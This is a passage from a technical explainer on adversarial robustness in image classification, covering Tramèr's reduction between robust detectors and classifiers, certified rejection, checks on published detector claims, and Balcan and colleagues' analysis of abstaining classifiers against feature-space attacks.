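3. If there is no such input, guess.

This classifier is correct whenever the attacker changes the image by at most ε/2. If the detector rejects the altered image, the search in step 2 will find an accepted input, because the clean image is within ε/2 and the detector accepts it. Any input the search finds is within ε/2 of the altered image, and therefore within ε of the clean one. The detector is robust up to ε, so its label for that input is correct. If the detector accepts the altered image in step 1, its label is correct for the same reason.

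The two-prototype example shows this in representation space. For the image at (1, 0), the detector is robust to moves of up to 1.45, so the classifier should be robust to moves of up to 0.725. Suppose an attacker moves the image to (1.7, 0), where the detector rejects it. From there, class A's disc is 0.15 away and class B's is 0.75 away. A search within 0.725 reaches only A's disc, so the classifier outputs A.

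Tramèr compares the construction to error-correcting codes. If a sender transmits every bit three times, the only valid messages are 000 and 111. The receiver can detect up to two errors but can correct only one.

The theorem also means that limits on classifiers apply to detectors at twice the budget. If no classifier can reach some accuracy at a budget of 0.1, no detector can reach it at 0.2. Tramèr applies this to a known conflict between clean and robust accuracy, but gives the detector's budget as half the classifier's, while the theorem supports the conclusion only at twice the classifier's.

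### The converse and certified rejection

The reverse construction starts with a classifier that is robust up to ε/2. The new detector rejects an input if the classifier gives a different label to any point within ε/2 of it. Suppose an attacker changes an image by ε and the detector accepts it with a wrong label. The classifier must then give that wrong label to every point within ε/2 of the altered image, including the point halfway back to the clean one. But that point is also within ε/2 of the clean image, where the classifier is correct by assumption, so no such attack can exist.

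Tramèr states this result for any metric, but the proof needs a point halfway between any two inputs. Such a point exists under the L2 and L∞ norms, but not under some other metrics. The construction also rejects clean images near a decision boundary, so the detector's accuracy on clean images is only as high as the classifier's accuracy under attack.

Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, tested a practical method related to this detector, an adversarially trained classifier that abstains on inputs within a certain distance of its decision boundary. Another version uses a certified classifier, which can prove that its label stays the same throughout a region, and rejects the input if the proof fails. This version may reject more inputs than necessary, because a proof can fail even when the label is stable.

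Certified results agree closely with the factor of two. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the classifier in Tramèr's comparison and for a detector that Sheikholeslami and colleagues published in 2021.

| Classifier's budget | Classifier | Detector's budget | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 39% | 8/255 | 37% |
| 8/255 | 33% | 16/255 | 32% |

Randomised smoothing is another common way to certify labels. The system adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the most common prediction. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5, a class that wins at least 90% of the time is safe against L2 changes up to 0.64. In *Robust Privacy* (2026), such a system abstains when it cannot establish the winning class with enough confidence. The study counts abstentions when it measures certified radii, since leaving them out would overstate the guarantee. When it tests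 actual attacks, it makes the system always answer, so that no attack fails merely because the system abstained. SPADE's published results include no certified accuracy to compare with the figures in the table.

### Checking published claims

Tramèr subtracts a detector's false rejection rate, missed attack rate and ordinary error rate from 100%, then compares the result with the best known classifier's accuracy at half the attack budget. The result usually understates the detector's claimed performance, because some images are counted twice. The table shows this comparison for detectors discussed earlier.

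| Detector | Dataset | Budget | Implied by detector | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | MNIST | L2, 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | MNIST | L2, 8.9 | 74% | 0% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2, 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
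| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | L2, 1.0 | 67% | 54% |

The MNIST result of Raghuram and colleagues cannot hold in the worst case. Their budget of 8.9 is larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could usually substitute a genuine image of another class.

Many of these detectors were tested only against static attacks. Tramèr treats the results as estimates of worst-case robustness, which some designers may not have intended. The comparison also depends on the best classifiers of the time, so a gap of 46 points is more convincing than one of 7.

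The adaptive test results in the FADER paper pass this check. Under attack, deep neural rejection had an accuracy of 71% on MNIST at an L2 budget of 1.5, and 53% on CIFAR-10 at 0.2. The corresponding classifiers would need at most those accuracies at half the budgets, 0.75 and 0.1. The classifiers in Tramèr's comparison reached 72% on MNIST at 2.1 and 66% on CIFAR-10 at 0.85. The FADER figures therefore do not imply a breakthrough, though they could still be too high.

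### What the reduction leaves open

The search in step 2 is easy in the two-prototype example because the accepted regions are discs. In pixel space, the classifier must find a nearby image whose representation falls inside an accepted region, which is a hard optimisation problem for a deep network. The theorem therefore does not rule out a task that has a fast robust detector but no fast robust classifier. Researchers have constructed artificial tasks where learning a robust classifier is computationally hard under standard cryptographic assumptions, and the reduction does not show that detection is also hard on them.

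Tramèr doubts that this loophole matters for natural images. Adversarial training can already reach 100% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 training images, so the difficulty seems to lie in generalising from limited data. The reduction uses the detector as it is and needs no extra training examples. If limited data is the main obstacle, unlimited computing time when classifying should not make the problem much easier. This argument is plausible but not a proof, and Tramèr presents it as an open question.

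Even if the argument is right, a factor of two in the budget can be valuable, and a detector can take much less computation than retraining a large network. The theorem also doesn't cover attacks whose size is not a distance, such as a sticker that covers one patch of an image.

### An attacker who can move features any distance

*An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2020) studies the case in which L has no useful limit. The attacker can move a representation any distance, but only within a random low-dimensional subspace. In the simplest case, the attacker can pick any point on one random line through the clean representation.

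They proved that this attacker beats any rule that must always answer. For at least one class, the attack succeeds on nearly all members with a probability of almost one half or more. In a ball so large that all the data sit near its centre, at least one class fills no more than half the volume. A random point in the ball therefore belongs to another class at least about half the time, and the attacker's random line from a member of that class may lead there. Separating the classes better does not help, because the attacker can travel far beyond the data.

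A rule that may abstain can do much better. Balcan and colleagues use the label of the nearest training example if it is within r, and reject the input otherwise. To cause an error, the attacker's line must pass within r of an example from a wrong class. If the nearest such example is at distance d, there are m training examples and the representation has n features, the probability is at most:

m(r/d)^(n−1)

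For the image at (1, 0), there is one wrong prototype and two features, so the bound is 1.55/3, or 0.52. With 512 features and the same distances, the bound falls below 10⁻¹⁴⁶, because a random line in so many dimensions almost never passes close to a given point. The bound also depends strongly on r/d. With 50,000 training examples and 512 features, a ratio of 0.9 gives a bound of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹, but a ratio of 0.99 gives 294, which doesn't limit the probability because it is greater than 1. A similar bound holds for subspaces with more dimensions, as long as they have far fewer than n dimensions.

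False rejections stay low only if the clean data form clusters that the training set covers. Suppose 100 balls of radius r/2 contain nearly all clean data, and each holds at least 1% of it. About 760 training examples are then enough to put at least one in every ball with 95% probability. In that case, the rule accepts any clean input inside the balls.

This result proves that abstention has an advantage over any classifier that uses only the representation. It is compatible with Tramèr's result because Tramèr's classifier searches nearby images and runs the network on each, so it can find the clean image's region even when the attacked representation is far away.

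### Do real networks meet the assumption?

Balcan and colleagues tested their rule on CIFAR-10 with 512 features. They trained the network by contrastive learning, which pulls the representations of related images together and pushes others apart. When training used class labels, the nearest training example belonged to the correct class for 94.3% of test images, compared with 84.5% without labels. The guarantee also requires wrong-class examples to lie well outside the acceptance radius.

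With a radius of 2 and class labels, the attacker succeeded on 33.4% of images. Deleting training examples that lay within 2 of another class reduced this to 4.8%, with 3.3% of clean images rejected. A linear classifier without rejection failed on 100%. The experiment computed these attacks on the representations, using a random direction, and never altered an image. It therefore tests the rule under the assumption but provides no evidence for the assumption.

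Evidence from real attacks mostly contradicts the assumption that attackers can move features only in a few random directions. In Vashagh and Razavi-Far's tests, a Mahalanobis detector accepted all the attacked CIFAR-10 images that had fooled the classifier. Under that assumption, almost none of those images would have landed so close to a wrong class. The number of dimensions gives no protection either. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so small changes to them may be able to move 512 features in every direction, though farther in some than in others.

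Work on directions in image space supports the same conclusion. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) links the directions that attacks exploit to those the network uses to classify. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) compares random subspaces with ones built from the network's gradients. A random subspace of 10 dimensions out of 3,072 typically captures about √(10/3,072), or 6%, of the gradient's length. A subspace aligned with the most common gradient directions can capture much more if the gradients for different images are similar.

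*Characterizing the Shape of Activation Space in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) is more favourable to the assumption. It reports that adversarial examples do not activate the internal structures associated with their target class. This would help a detector against attackers who aim only to change the label, but an adaptive attacker can also aim to make the input resemble the target class.

Balcan and colleagues call their model an abstraction and accept that no defence works against an attacker who can move features any distance in every direction. They also extend the theorem to directions that are not uniformly random, showing that the bound grows by a factor of about κ if no set of directions is more than κ times as likely as under a uniform choice. An attacker who follows the gradient straight towards a prototype chooses the direction deliberately, so no finite κ covers that case.
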